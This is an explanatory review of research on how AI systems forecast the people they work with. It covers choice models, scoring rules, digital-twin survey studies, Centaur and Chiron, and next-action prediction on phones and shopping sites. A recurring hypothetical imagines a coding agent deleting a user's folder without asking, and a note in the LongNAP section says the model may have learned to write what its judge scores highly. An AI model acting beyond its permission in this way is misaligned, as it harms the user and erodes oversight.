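# How accurately an AI can predict the people it works with, and the limits of predicting itself

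## What it means for an AI to predict the people it works with

Many AI systems act on predictions about people. A recommender predicts what a viewer will watch next, and an agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) predicts whether the person it works for would approve of its next action. The prediction may be an explicit number, such as a 90% chance of approval, or it may be implicit in a neural network and visible only in the system's behavior. Research on these predictions comes from survey research, economics, robotics and machine learning, which measure success in different ways.

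For example, a user might ask a coding agent to free disk space on a project server. The agent finds that most of the space is taken up by a folder of old test outputs, which the user has never mentioned. It can delete the folder, ask first, or leave it alone, and the right choice depends largely on whether the user would allow the deletion.

The user in this case is an operator, which here means anyone who deploys, instructs, supervises or works beside an AI system, including a manager who reviews the agent's work at the end of the week. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* uses the word more narrowly, for those who build on the company's programming interface, and treats end users as a separate group. The operator model is whatever part of the system produces its forecasts of an operator, whether that is an explicit profile or something learned inside the network.

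### Four targets

"Would the user allow it?" can mean several things. An answer or choice is what she says when asked, for instance on a settings page that asks whether agents may delete old test outputs. Her next action is what she does unprompted, such as opening the folder or emptying it herself. An approval is her decision on a specific proposal from the system, such as deleting this folder now. A reaction is what she does in response to the system's behaviour, such as restoring the folder from a backup and withdrawing the agent's permission to delete.

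These targets differ in practice. She may tick the box for general permission on the settings page and still refuse this deletion, because the folder holds the only copy of one result. Or she may approve it without reading the request and be angry the next day.

The evidence also differs. Answers and approvals leave a record of both question and response, and actions leave a log. Reactions leave a record only for what the agent did. If the agent asks before deleting something, nobody learns how the user would have reacted to a silent deletion, and an agent that always asks will never collect that data.

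### Three routes to a forecast

The simplest way to predict a person is to average over similar people. If 85% of developers let agents delete old test outputs, the agent can estimate an 85% chance that this developer will too. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2026) built one set of simulated survey respondents in roughly this way, by giving a language model a few lines on a person's ideology, party, race, gender and age and asking it to answer as that person would. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) call such descriptions coarse representations and note that a researcher can combine models of individuals into a model of any group, but cannot break a group model down into individuals.

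A system can instead work from the person's own record. Park and colleagues did this too, using two-hour interviews and long questionnaires from the same people. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same kind of task. The model receives some of a person's survey answers, on family and work for example, and predicts an answer withheld from the model, such as how far the person thinks cheating on tax is justifiable. A model can also use a record to infer answers the person never gave. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions being enrolled in school, which suggests that this person probably has no workplace supervisor.

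An AI's record of a person is limited, however. Six approved deletions of cache files give the coding agent little evidence about whether the person would approve deleting a database. When the record doesn't cover a case, the AI tends to fall back on what the average person would do. Ye and colleagues note that general-purpose language models often rely on demographic stereotypes even when they have personal material to work with.

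The remaining route is to assume that the person has goals, infer them from behaviour, and ask what someone with those goals would do. Goals carry over to situations that appear nowhere in the record, and this is the main attraction. The usual tool is the noisily rational choice model, also known as the Boltzmann model, which *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces to work by Luce in 1959. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), it is the most popular model of imperfect choice in reward inference, the field that reasons backwards from behaviour to goals. It has one line:

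P(action) ∝ exp(b × utility of the action)

Utility is how much the user values the result, and b sets how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose allowing the deletion has utility 2 for her and refusing has utility 1. With b = 1 the two terms are exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, so she allows it with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. With b = 3 the probability rises to 95%. With b = 0 it is 50% regardless of the utilities.

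The agent can also use the same formula to infer a user's goal from her choices. Suppose the agent considers two goals equally likely. The user wants either free space, which makes allowing a deletion worth 1 more than refusing it, or a complete history, which makes refusing worth 1 more. She then refuses a similar deletion. With b = 1, she had a 73% chance of refusing if she wants the history and a 27% chance if she wants the space, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the history goal from 50% to 73%. The chance that she allows the next deletion is then 0.73 × 0.27 + 0.27 × 0.73, or about 39%.

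*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form by considering a person who settles for results that fall short of the best by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would fit that description, and the exponential is the one with maximum entropy, which means that it adds no further assumption about how she chooses. The larger the shortfall, the smaller b becomes. As the shortfall goes to zero, b goes to infinity and the person becomes perfectly rational.

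One known weakness of the formula is that only b multiplied by the difference in utility matters, so a careless person with strong preferences looks the same as a careful person with weak ones. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* raises another problem, which is that the probability depends on how good an action is but not on how hard that is to find out. Under the formula, a user who has to check four thousand files would be as reliable as a user who has to check one, if the stakes were the same.

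People also err in consistent ways. A user who never reads past the first line of a request makes the same mistake every time, so no value of b describes her well. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers an alternative that allows for systematic error and adapts to the individual over a short stretch of behaviour, and it predicted people better in the paper's experiments. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that human motives do not reduce entirely to utilities, because people also act on reasons and on evaluative concepts that a single number leaves out.

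Language models can make a related error without using the formula. Park and colleagues found that in five economic games with real money, their simulated participants stayed closer to the highest-earning choice than the real participants did, much as if b had been set too high.

### How to score a forecast

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right, so an agent that forecasts 100 verdicts and gets 90 right has an accuracy of 90%. Whether that is good depends on the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs overall. If the user approves 90 of 100 deletions, an agent that always forecasts "yes" also scores 90%, but it misses all ten refusals. Approval rates in real use can be high enough for this to matter. The same effect appears in survey data. In the study by Park and colleagues, always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and simulations built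 from demographic descriptions reached only 60.4%.

Researchers also score predictions differently. Park and colleagues required an exact match on survey questions, and random guessing scored 35% under that rule. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave partial credit for close answers, so a forecast of 6 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.833 when the person said 5. In another evaluation, by Peng and colleagues and cited by Kinzinger and Hartmann, random answers scored 0.629. Percentages from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

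AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so an agent gains no advantage by always saying yes. Suppose a user refused two deletions and allowed three, and refusals are the positive cases. The agent had predicted a 0.6 and a 0.3 chance of refusal for the two she refused, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three she allowed. There are six ways to pair a refused deletion with an allowed one, and the refused one has the higher number in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An agent that gives every deletion the same number gets 0.5, because ties count as half.

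AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Halving all five leaves it at 0.83, although the agent now gives the refusals much too low a chance. Calibration measures how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which AUC does not. If the agent gives each of 50 deletions a 70% chance of approval and the user approves 35, it is well calibrated at that level. If she approves only 25, it is overconfident. But if a user approves 90% of requests, an agent that gives every request a 90% chance of approval is perfectly calibrated and still can't tell which ones she will refuse.

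A proper scoring rule rewards both qualities, and a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best under it by reporting its true belief. The standard example is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose an agent believes an outcome is 70% likely. Its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.30 if it exaggerates and reports 1. Without the squaring, exaggerating would give the better expected score, 0.30 instead of 0.42. Park and colleagues used the Brier score for 200 of their participants, and compared it with the score a forecaster would get by using the sample's overall distribution of answers to each question.

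### Normalised accuracy, and why it is not a ceiling

People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice. Normalised accuracy is meant to account for this by dividing the system's accuracy by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants gave the same survey answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. The best simulations based only on interviews and questionnaires matched 72.8% of the original answers, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.92.

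A system can score above 1.0, although Kinzinger and Hartmann refer to a "human self-consistency ceiling". If someone gives answer A 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, she repeats herself when she says A twice or the other answer twice, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A predictor that always says A is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 80 / 68, or 1.18.

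A retest compares two noisy answers, while a good predictor adds no noise of its own, so it can agree with a person more closely than the person agrees with themselves. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed this effect in a simulation. Two artificial annotators labelled examples by the same probabilistic rule, and a simple statistical model learned from their noisy labels. The model's agreement with the annotators, measured by F1 score, was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. Richie and colleagues point out that because both annotators followed the same rule, the result also applies to one person who labels everything twice. The model does need access to most of what drives the labels. Without a variable that strongly influenced the annotators' decisions, it agreed with them less than they agreed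 with each other.

If a person's answers on different occasions are independent, a predictor that knows her leanings but not her mood on the day does best by always naming her most likely answer. The accuracy of this strategy is the limit, and it lies between her repeat rate and the square root of that rate. For the person above, the range is 68% to 82%, and the true figure is 80%. By the same reasoning, the 79.5% repeat rate in the survey data puts the limit between 79.5% and about 89%, so the simulations reached between 82% and 92% of the highest possible accuracy.

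Correlations have the same kind of limit. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) states the standard result that even a perfect predictor cannot correlate with a noisy measure more strongly than the square root of the measure's reliability. A reliability of 0.64 allows a correlation of at most 0.80. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) accordingly reports two benchmarks, one for a typical human rater and one for an ideal predictor free of rater noise.

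Real answers are not independent, which can instead make normalised accuracy understate how good a predictor is. If the 80% person remembers her first answer and repeats it, her repeat rate is 100%. The best predictor still gets 80%, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 even though it can't be improved. Answers also depend on passing circumstances. When Park and colleagues scored the same simulations against the answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.7%, which suggests that some of what the interviews and questionnaires picked up was specific to that moment.

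How results are averaged can also mislead. For personality traits, the simulations correlated with participants at 0.86, and participants correlated with their own retest at 0.95. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.91, but the published normalised value is 1.00. Park and colleagues appear to have divided person by person and then averaged the ratios, and a few people with low consistency can raise such an average. In their main text, they now give raw accuracy next to the retest figure instead, which is the safer way to read any result of this kind.

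### Why an operator is harder to forecast than the weather

All of these measures suit weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect the weather, but an operator can react to the agent and its forecasts. If the agent proposes to delete a folder, she may explain that it holds the only copy of a result, and the exchange changes what both of them do next. If she is told that the agent expected her to agree, she may agree to save time or refuse because the presumption annoys her. Whether any forecast would still be right after she heard it is a mathematical question about fixed points. She can also predict the agent's behavior. If she knows that it deletes whatever it expects her to allow, she may start to refuse harmless requests so that it learns to be careful with the important ones. Her refusals are then partly messages to the agent, and it will misread her if it treats them as plain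 evidence of what she wants to keep.

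## Predicting how a particular person will answer or choose

Researchers have two main ways to make a language model predict a particular person's answers or choices. They can put the person's own words or past answers into the prompt, or they can train the model on many people's answers and choices so that it learns which answers tend to go together. Most of the evidence comes from survey questions and laboratory tasks, where researchers can compare each prediction with what the person answered or chose.

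### Putting a person into the prompt

Park and colleagues based their simulations on two-hour interviews that an AI interviewer held with each of 1,052 Americans. The interviewer followed a script that ran from the person's life story to their views on current social issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running US survey of attitudes and behaviour), took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, personality test and games.

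In an earlier version of the study, titled *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, OpenAI's GPT-4o made the forecasts in several steps. It first wrote short notes on the transcript from the viewpoint of four experts, such as a psychologist and a political scientist, to draw out what the participant had implied but not stated. For each survey question, it picked the expert whose notes were most relevant. It then received the whole transcript, those notes and the question in one prompt, and reasoned step by step towards the answer the participant would give. None of these steps depends on the topic, so the same procedure works for any question that can be written as text.

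The table gives the results for that version. The survey column shows normalised accuracy, and the other two show correlations normalised in the same way.

| What the model received | Survey answers | Personality | Economic games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Questionnaires | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Interview and questionnaires | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Age, gender, race and ideology | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
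| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

Given only four demographic facts about a person, the model scores 0.74 on the survey, and a two-hour interview raises that to 0.83. Much of the interview is redundant. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the score fell only to 0.79. A bullet-point summary of the interview scored 0.81, so the model relies mostly on what people said rather than how they said it.

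None of the differences in the games column is statistically significant, not even the one between 0.66 from the interview and 0.48 from demographics, because scores varied so much between participants. Park and colleagues therefore treat the games as a case where self-reports do not clearly help. The games are the part of the test closest to real behaviour, since the participants kept the money.

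The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. With interviews alone, raw accuracy on the survey rose from 65.7% to 69.4%. Part of this increase comes from scoring the new headline figures against answers from the first session instead of the second. Against the second session, simulations with both sources score 70.7%, compared with roughly 68% before (0.86 × 79.5%). A gain of two or three points is small for such a large change of model, which suggests that accuracy is now limited more by the information about the person than by the model's ability.

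Park and colleagues also looked at how the model gets its answers. It infers some of them, but it finds others in the interview, because the participant mentioned the relevant fact while talking about something else. This makes it hard to know how well the model would score on unrelated questions. The researchers checked all 54,694 pairings of survey items and interview questions for duplicates and removed 27 survey items, but this check doesn't address facts that participants volunteered. A real assistant may fairly use such facts too, but it will do worse on topics that never came up. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

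### Digital twins compared with their originals

Researchers often call a language model that imitates one real person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) introduced a public dataset for building digital twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. Answering them took 2.42 hours on average, over four sessions. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, twins built from these data had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after normalisation.

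Peng, Gui, Toubia and colleagues (2025) then gave these twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked each twin the same questions as its human counterpart. To find out what the personal data contributed, they also ran the model with less information or none.

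| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

With partial credit for close answers, the twins scored 0.119 higher than random answers, but 0.105 of that gain was possible without knowing anything about the person. Predictions based on the person's full set of answers were not significantly more accurate than predictions based on 14 demographic facts.

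Accuracy can be high while the correlation across people is low. Suppose users rate from 1 to 7 how comfortable they are with an agent deleting old test outputs, and they all answer 4, 5 or 6. A model that forecasts 5 for everyone is never more than one point off, so it scores at least 0.833 for every user. But its forecasts don't show which users are more comfortable than others, which is what the correlation measures.

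The correlation can also improve when accuracy does not. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. With demographics only, the twins might both answer 3, each one point off. With full data they might answer 3 and 5, which are still one point off but put the two people in the right order. On the real outcome behind this example, the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. An agent deciding which of its many users to ask first needs the correlation, but the average error matters more if it must guess one user's exact answer.

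The correlations in the table compare different people on the same question. Researchers can also correlate the forecasts with one person's answers across many questions, which usually gives a much higher figure. Most people agree more with "I try to be polite" than with "I enjoy hurting others", so a model can get one person's pattern of answers roughly right from general knowledge. Peng and colleagues point out that the high correlations in the study by Park and colleagues are of this second kind.

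Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same gap when they reran the Twin-2K-500 test with six language models. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations within a person were much higher. The twins also failed to reproduce many human errors. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse, five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. In a guessing task where only 30% of people choose the option that wins most often, every model always chose it. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 known effects that the human participants had shown.

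Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results with twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly household survey. They tested the twins on 183 questions whose answers the models had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the figure from the 19 new studies. The test questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Inferring a person's working hours from her other answers about her job is easier than inferring her opinion of an unfamiliar advertisement from her personality scores. The two studies also used different models and populations, so the comparison is rough.

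The relevance of the record therefore seems to matter more than its length. When Zhang and Ma tested this on personality questions, a small set of closely related facts about a person predicted their answers nearly as well as everything the researchers had, while demographics alone did much worse. For a coding agent predicting whether its user would approve deleting a file, a few of the user's earlier decisions about deletions would then be more useful than a long record of their views on other things.

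Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Correlations were lower on political questions and on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than another. The twins' answers also tended to be more favourable to technology than those of the people they simulated. For example, their answers showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If the same bias appears when a model predicts how people feel about AI agents, the model will overestimate how much people will accept.

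### Training on many people's choices

The second method changes the model itself. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which cover more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

In one of these experiments, the participant repeatedly chooses between four options to win points. One record begins with 84 points for option L, 90 for G, 53 for O and 24 for U, after which the participant mostly presses G. Centaur takes such a record up to a certain point and predicts the next key. Its only information about the participant is what they have done so far in the task, with no interview or profile.

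Binz and colleagues tested the model on participants whose records it had not seen, and it predicted their choices better than the specialised models psychologists use for such tasks. They also tested it on a task with a new cover story, one with a new structure, and one in logical reasoning, a subject missing from the training data. Kinzinger and Hartmann say the model generalises to new tasks and domains.

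*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports scores for Centaur and a specialised model on the two-step task, in which the first of two choices affects which options come next. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, which are lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice the person actually makes. Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model scored 0.588. Converted to probabilities, this means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a 60% chance and the specialised model gave it 56%, compared with 50% for a coin toss between two options. Centaur is better, but a single human choice in this task remains hard to predict.

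The comparison also says less about individuals than it may seem to. According to the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, each specialised model used one set of parameters for all participants. For choices between money now and money later, the specialised model values a delayed payment as

value = amount / (1 + a × delay)

where a measures impatience. Take a choice between $60 today and $100 in 100 days. For a patient person with a = 0.002 per day, the later payment is worth 100 / 1.2, or about $83, so she waits. For an impatient person with a = 0.02, it is worth 100 / 3, or about $33, and she takes the $60. A model with a single value of a must make the same forecast for both, while Centaur can see from earlier choices which kind of person it is dealing with. Part of its lead may come from this adaptation to the individual, which a specialised model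 with personal parameters could also provide.

The 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour without cognition. He acknowledges that the published version softened the claim. The supplement still lists criteria that the psychologist Allen Newell proposed for a unified theory, and argues that Centaur is the first model to meet most of them. It also concedes that Centaur is limited to experiments that researchers can express in words.

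This dispute is about explanation, and a forecast can be useful without one. But the dispute matters when the model is used outside the laboratory, because a model that has learned the patterns of particular experiments may have learned little about the person. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they based digital twins on Centaur than on a GPT model. They suggest that Centaur's older underlying Llama model or the format of the questions may be responsible, so this is weak evidence against the method. Kinzinger and Hartmann also report on Psych-201, a later benchmark by Binz and others. On that benchmark, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it less similar to people, and telling an assistant to play a particular person did not improve its forecasts of individuals.

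In a paper dated November 2026, Ye and colleagues apply the same method to a wider range of material. Their model, Chiron, learned from questionnaires, essays, blogs and social-media posts. It learned to predict withheld answers, to estimate scores for 109 traits and attitudes from its internal summary of a person, and to reproduce the spread of answers in whole groups. Estimating the trait scores is meant to make the model condense a messy record into stable tendencies that also help it predict answers to new questions.

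In one demonstration, researchers took a short record of an invented person's habits and replaced three disorganised habits with organised ones, one at a time. Before the first change and after each one, they asked Chiron and the Qwen model it is based on to predict how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chiron's forecast rose steadily from 2.26 to 2.87, 3.57 and 4.35. Qwen's stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 until the last change, then jumped to 4.96. Chiron responded more gradually to mixed evidence, but there was no real answer to show whether its forecasts were right.

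The main test used real answers, and Chiron's mean accuracy across 29 domains was 0.504. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, given the same records and questions, scored between 0.393 and 0.418, and the original Qwen model scored 0.382. Chiron's developers ran these tests themselves.

Chiron's lead was much larger in the domains it had trained on. For new people in those 25 domains, it scored 0.522 and the best competitor scored 0.425. In the four domains missing from this part of its training, it scored 0.391 and the best competitor scored 0.370. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from training on the same kinds of questionnaire. A company with thousands of past approval decisions could expect some benefit from training a model on them, but these results give less reason to expect a large gain on a new kind of decision.

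### Why groups are easier than individuals

A model can predict a group's answers accurately overall while getting nearly every individual's answer wrong. Suppose a model forecasts how five users will rate, from 1 to 7, their comfort with an agent deleting old test outputs.

| User | Real answer | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| B | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| D | 7 | 4 | −3 |
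| E | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |

The average forecast matches the average answer exactly because the errors cancel. Four of the five individual forecasts are wrong, and the average absolute error across all five is 1.6 points. With partial credit, accuracy is still 0.73, close to that of the digital twins, although the correlation between forecasts and answers is only 0.04.

Errors cancel out in an average only if some are too high and others too low. If the model slightly overestimates everyone's comfort with AI, its average will be too high however large the group is. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread), and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers calculate that the twins estimated a group's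 average about as well as a survey of ten real people would.

The forecasts in the table also run only from 4 to 5, while the real answers run from 2 to 7. Language models' predictions often vary less than people's real answers. The twins' answers varied less than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. When Ye and colleagues had models estimate personality from Reddit posts, the spread of the estimates was about 40% of the real spread for the three frontier models and 57% for Chiron.

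Forecasts of individuals can reasonably vary less than the real answers, because a forecaster who knows little about a person makes smaller errors by staying near the average. In the standard linear case, forecasts that correlate at 0.5 with the real answers should have half the spread of those answers. This becomes a problem when someone uses the forecasts as a simulated population, because user D, who gave the highest rating, and user A, who is likely to object, both look like everyone else.

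Compression also exaggerates the results of simulated experiments. Researchers often report an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a new wording raises the average answer by half a point and the standard deviation is 1, the effect is 0.5. If the model correctly predicts the half-point rise but its simulated people have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the effect becomes 2.0.

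In the earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues, simulations based on interviews overestimated the effect in each of five experiments, although the simulated and human effect sizes correlated almost perfectly (0.98). In an experiment on power and trust, the human effect was 0.36 and the simulated effect was 2.97. Simulations based only on demographics also produced a significant effect in an experiment where the human participants showed none.

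Predicting the direction of an effect is easier, because the model only has to predict which group will score higher. In 15 experiments that Ye and colleagues kept out of the training data, Chiron got the direction right in 38 of 42 cases (90.5%), and the general models did so in 33 to 35. The models differed far more on the size of the effects, where Chiron was off by 0.224 on average and the three frontier models by 1.254 to 3.895.

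With its more realistic spread, Chiron reproduced fewer of the significant effects in the human data: 20, compared with 29 to 31 for the general models. But it correctly showed no effect in 14 cases, compared with only 2 to 5 for the general models. Ye and colleagues attribute the general models' exaggeration to the training that makes them helpful assistants. The original Qwen model, with an average error of 0.798, did exaggerate less than the frontier models, but it also differs from them in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

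The same model produced both the 90.5% and the 0.504. A developer predicting which of two permission screens users will prefer can expect much better forecasts than an agent predicting what one user will click.

### How well people do on the same questions

The usual human baseline in this research is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again, which Park and colleagues measured at 79.5% after two weeks. For Twin-2K-500, the raw and normalised figures imply a repeat rate of about 0.82, with partial credit for near misses. Ye and colleagues compare Chiron with other language models but not with people's repeat rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error could be removed.

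Park and colleagues compared their two-week figures with reliability estimates from survey panels that question the same people every two years. The two-week figure was higher for 108 of 131 questions. An operator model that relies on a two-year-old interview will therefore probably disagree with the person's current answers more often than it would in these tests, even if it could have predicted their answers perfectly at the time of the interview.

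Repeating an answer is also different from predicting it. Neither Park and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues asked a spouse, friend or colleague to predict the same answers, or asked participants to guess what they would say next time. Those comparisons would be more useful for deciding whether to rely on an AI's forecast. When a manager is away, her team can't ask her, so the practical alternative to the agent's guess is a guess from a colleague who knows her.

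Peng and colleagues asked human experts to predict how the digital twins would behave, but not how the people would. The experts were generally unable to do so. Developers may therefore have trouble guessing where an operator model will go wrong, and will have to test it on the people and decisions it is meant for.

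## Predicting what a person will do next on a computer

Someone using a computer, unlike someone answering a survey question, doesn't choose from a list of options or act at a set time. When a coding agent reports that the disk is full, its user might open the folder of old test outputs, search her email for the project's name, message a colleague or go to lunch. The system has to predict both what she will do and when, because a forecast that she will open the folder is of little use if she doesn't do so until tomorrow.

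Such forecasts are also hard to score, because "opens the project folder" and "looks through old test outputs" may describe the same action. Researchers can ask a language model to judge how closely a forecast resembles what happened, or they can restrict the task so that it has one exact answer. With either method, forecasts have so far been wrong far more often than right.

### Learning from a month of phone use

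*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes LongNAP, a system that takes a user's last sixteen actions and predicts the next eight. A language model served as the judge in both training and testing. Each action is a short description, such as switching to a browser tab and scrolling through it, and covers about 15 seconds on average, so a forecast spans roughly two minutes of phone use. The forecast puts the actions in order but gives no clock times, so it tests timing only loosely.

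The data came from 1.9 million screenshots taken by the phones of 20 adults throughout four weeks in spring 2021. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) wrote about 360,000 descriptions of what people did, because asking them to describe everything themselves would have been impractical. The labelling software, NAPsack, can also use clicks and keystrokes, but the phone recordings contained none, which probably made the labels worse. When the researchers compared NAPsack's descriptions of three desktop sessions with human ones, the average similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.70 with clicks and keystrokes and 0.60 without them. A forecast of phone use can therefore score lower because it contradicts a wrong label.

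LongNAP makes each forecast in two steps. Suppose a researcher has just read the reviews of her paper. The model first writes a line of reasoning about what she might do and uses it to search its earlier notes on her. The search returns up to five notes and favours recent ones by multiplying each note's relevance score by exp(−0.5 × age in days), which leaves about 3% of the score after a week. The notes might record that she tends to divide work among her co-authors and messages them on Slack. The model then revises its reasoning using these notes and predicts that she will check her experiments and message her co-authors.

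LongNAP is trained with reinforcement learning. For each moment in the record, it produces four complete forecasts, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash scores each one from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the user did next. Training makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring forecasts more likely, and the system saves the best reasoning as a new note. No person has to supply the right answer, because the next two minutes of the recording show what the user did.

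Shaikh and colleagues first trained a separate LongNAP model for each person on two weeks of data, tuned it on the third week and tested it on the fourth. These models scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for Gemini with relevant examples from the person's past in its prompt. To test LongNAP on people it had never seen, they trained one model on ten of the users, tuned it on five others and tested it on the remaining five. This model averaged about 0.26, and Gemini about 0.23. LongNAP could still take notes on each new person during this test, and the researchers suspect that the personal models do so much better because they are trained on the individual's own data.

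An average similarity of 0.38 is hard to interpret, so they also counted the forecasts that Gemini scored at 0.5 or higher. A score of 0.5 means the forecast has roughly the right actions, but some details or the order are wrong.

| Moments included | Forecasts allowed for each | Share with a score of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 17.1% |
| All | 20, of which any may succeed | 36.3% |
| The most confident tenth | 1 | 25.9% |

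The 36.3% shows what the model can produce, but an assistant couldn't use it directly because it wouldn't know which of the 20 forecasts was right. The threshold also excludes forecasts that get only the general activity right. In one example, a user looking at a property map clicked eight price markers in a row. The forecast predicted that the user would be on the same site but would set a price filter and open a listing, and it scored 0.20.

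Gemini models labelled the data, rewarded LongNAP during training and graded the test, so LongNAP may partly have learned to write what Gemini scores highly. As a check, two authors compared forecasts by hand. LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons and Gemini with retrieved examples won 58.5%, so the improvement seems real. The comparisons don't show whether people would set the same threshold for a good forecast as Gemini did.

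### Shopping sessions with one exact answer

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the task to shopping on Amazon. Over four weeks, a browser plug-in logged each action 51 people took and the page it happened on, and occasionally asked them to explain an action. A survey and an optional interview supplied a persona, a written description of each user's background, personality and shopping habits. For the test, the researchers left out scrolling, which made up two thirds of the recorded actions, and kept clicking, typing and leaving. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the exact button or the exact search text.

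The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, predicted 21.5% of actions with the persona and 22.1% without it. Predicting the type of action was much easier, since 87% of the test actions were clicks. More than three quarters of GPT-4.1's errors were clicks on the wrong button.

The models were especially poor at predicting when a user would leave. Users left at 40 of the 902 steps in the test. GPT-4.1 predicted five of these departures, but also predicted a departure at 24 steps where the user stayed. Two of the other three models never predicted one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards completing the purchase. Most real visits end without one. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) describes a larger set of Amazon logs, in which 27,433 of 31,865 sessions (86%) ended with no purchase.

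Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, used the same shopping data to test whether a model could write the persona from browsing alone. For each action, Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructs the choices that were visible on the page and suggests beliefs that would explain the user's choice. For instance, a user who picked a decorative air freshener from eight versions may value subtle luxury. The system keeps up to 50 varied beliefs for each user and writes seven personas that could explain them. The researchers used the best-rated persona to predict actions. The process costs about $79 per user.

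The table shows how often two models predicted the exact next action, for 15 users and 985 actions.

| Persona in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.14% | 19.09% |
| From surveys and interviews | 8.83% | 17.06% |
| Inferred from browsing | 11.78% | 25.69% |

The model predicted slightly worse with a persona based on what users said about themselves than with no persona. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a list of general traits gives the model a fixed character to play but little help in choosing between the links on a page. The inferred persona describes particular decisions, such as comparing the specifications of handlebar tape before buying, and these resemble those the model has to predict.

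This doesn't mean the system understood the users better than they understood themselves. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred persona's format may simply suit the task, and they did not test the survey persona rewritten as episodes. When they estimated personality from browsing, the estimates correlated with users' own scores at only 0.10 on average, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of 46.

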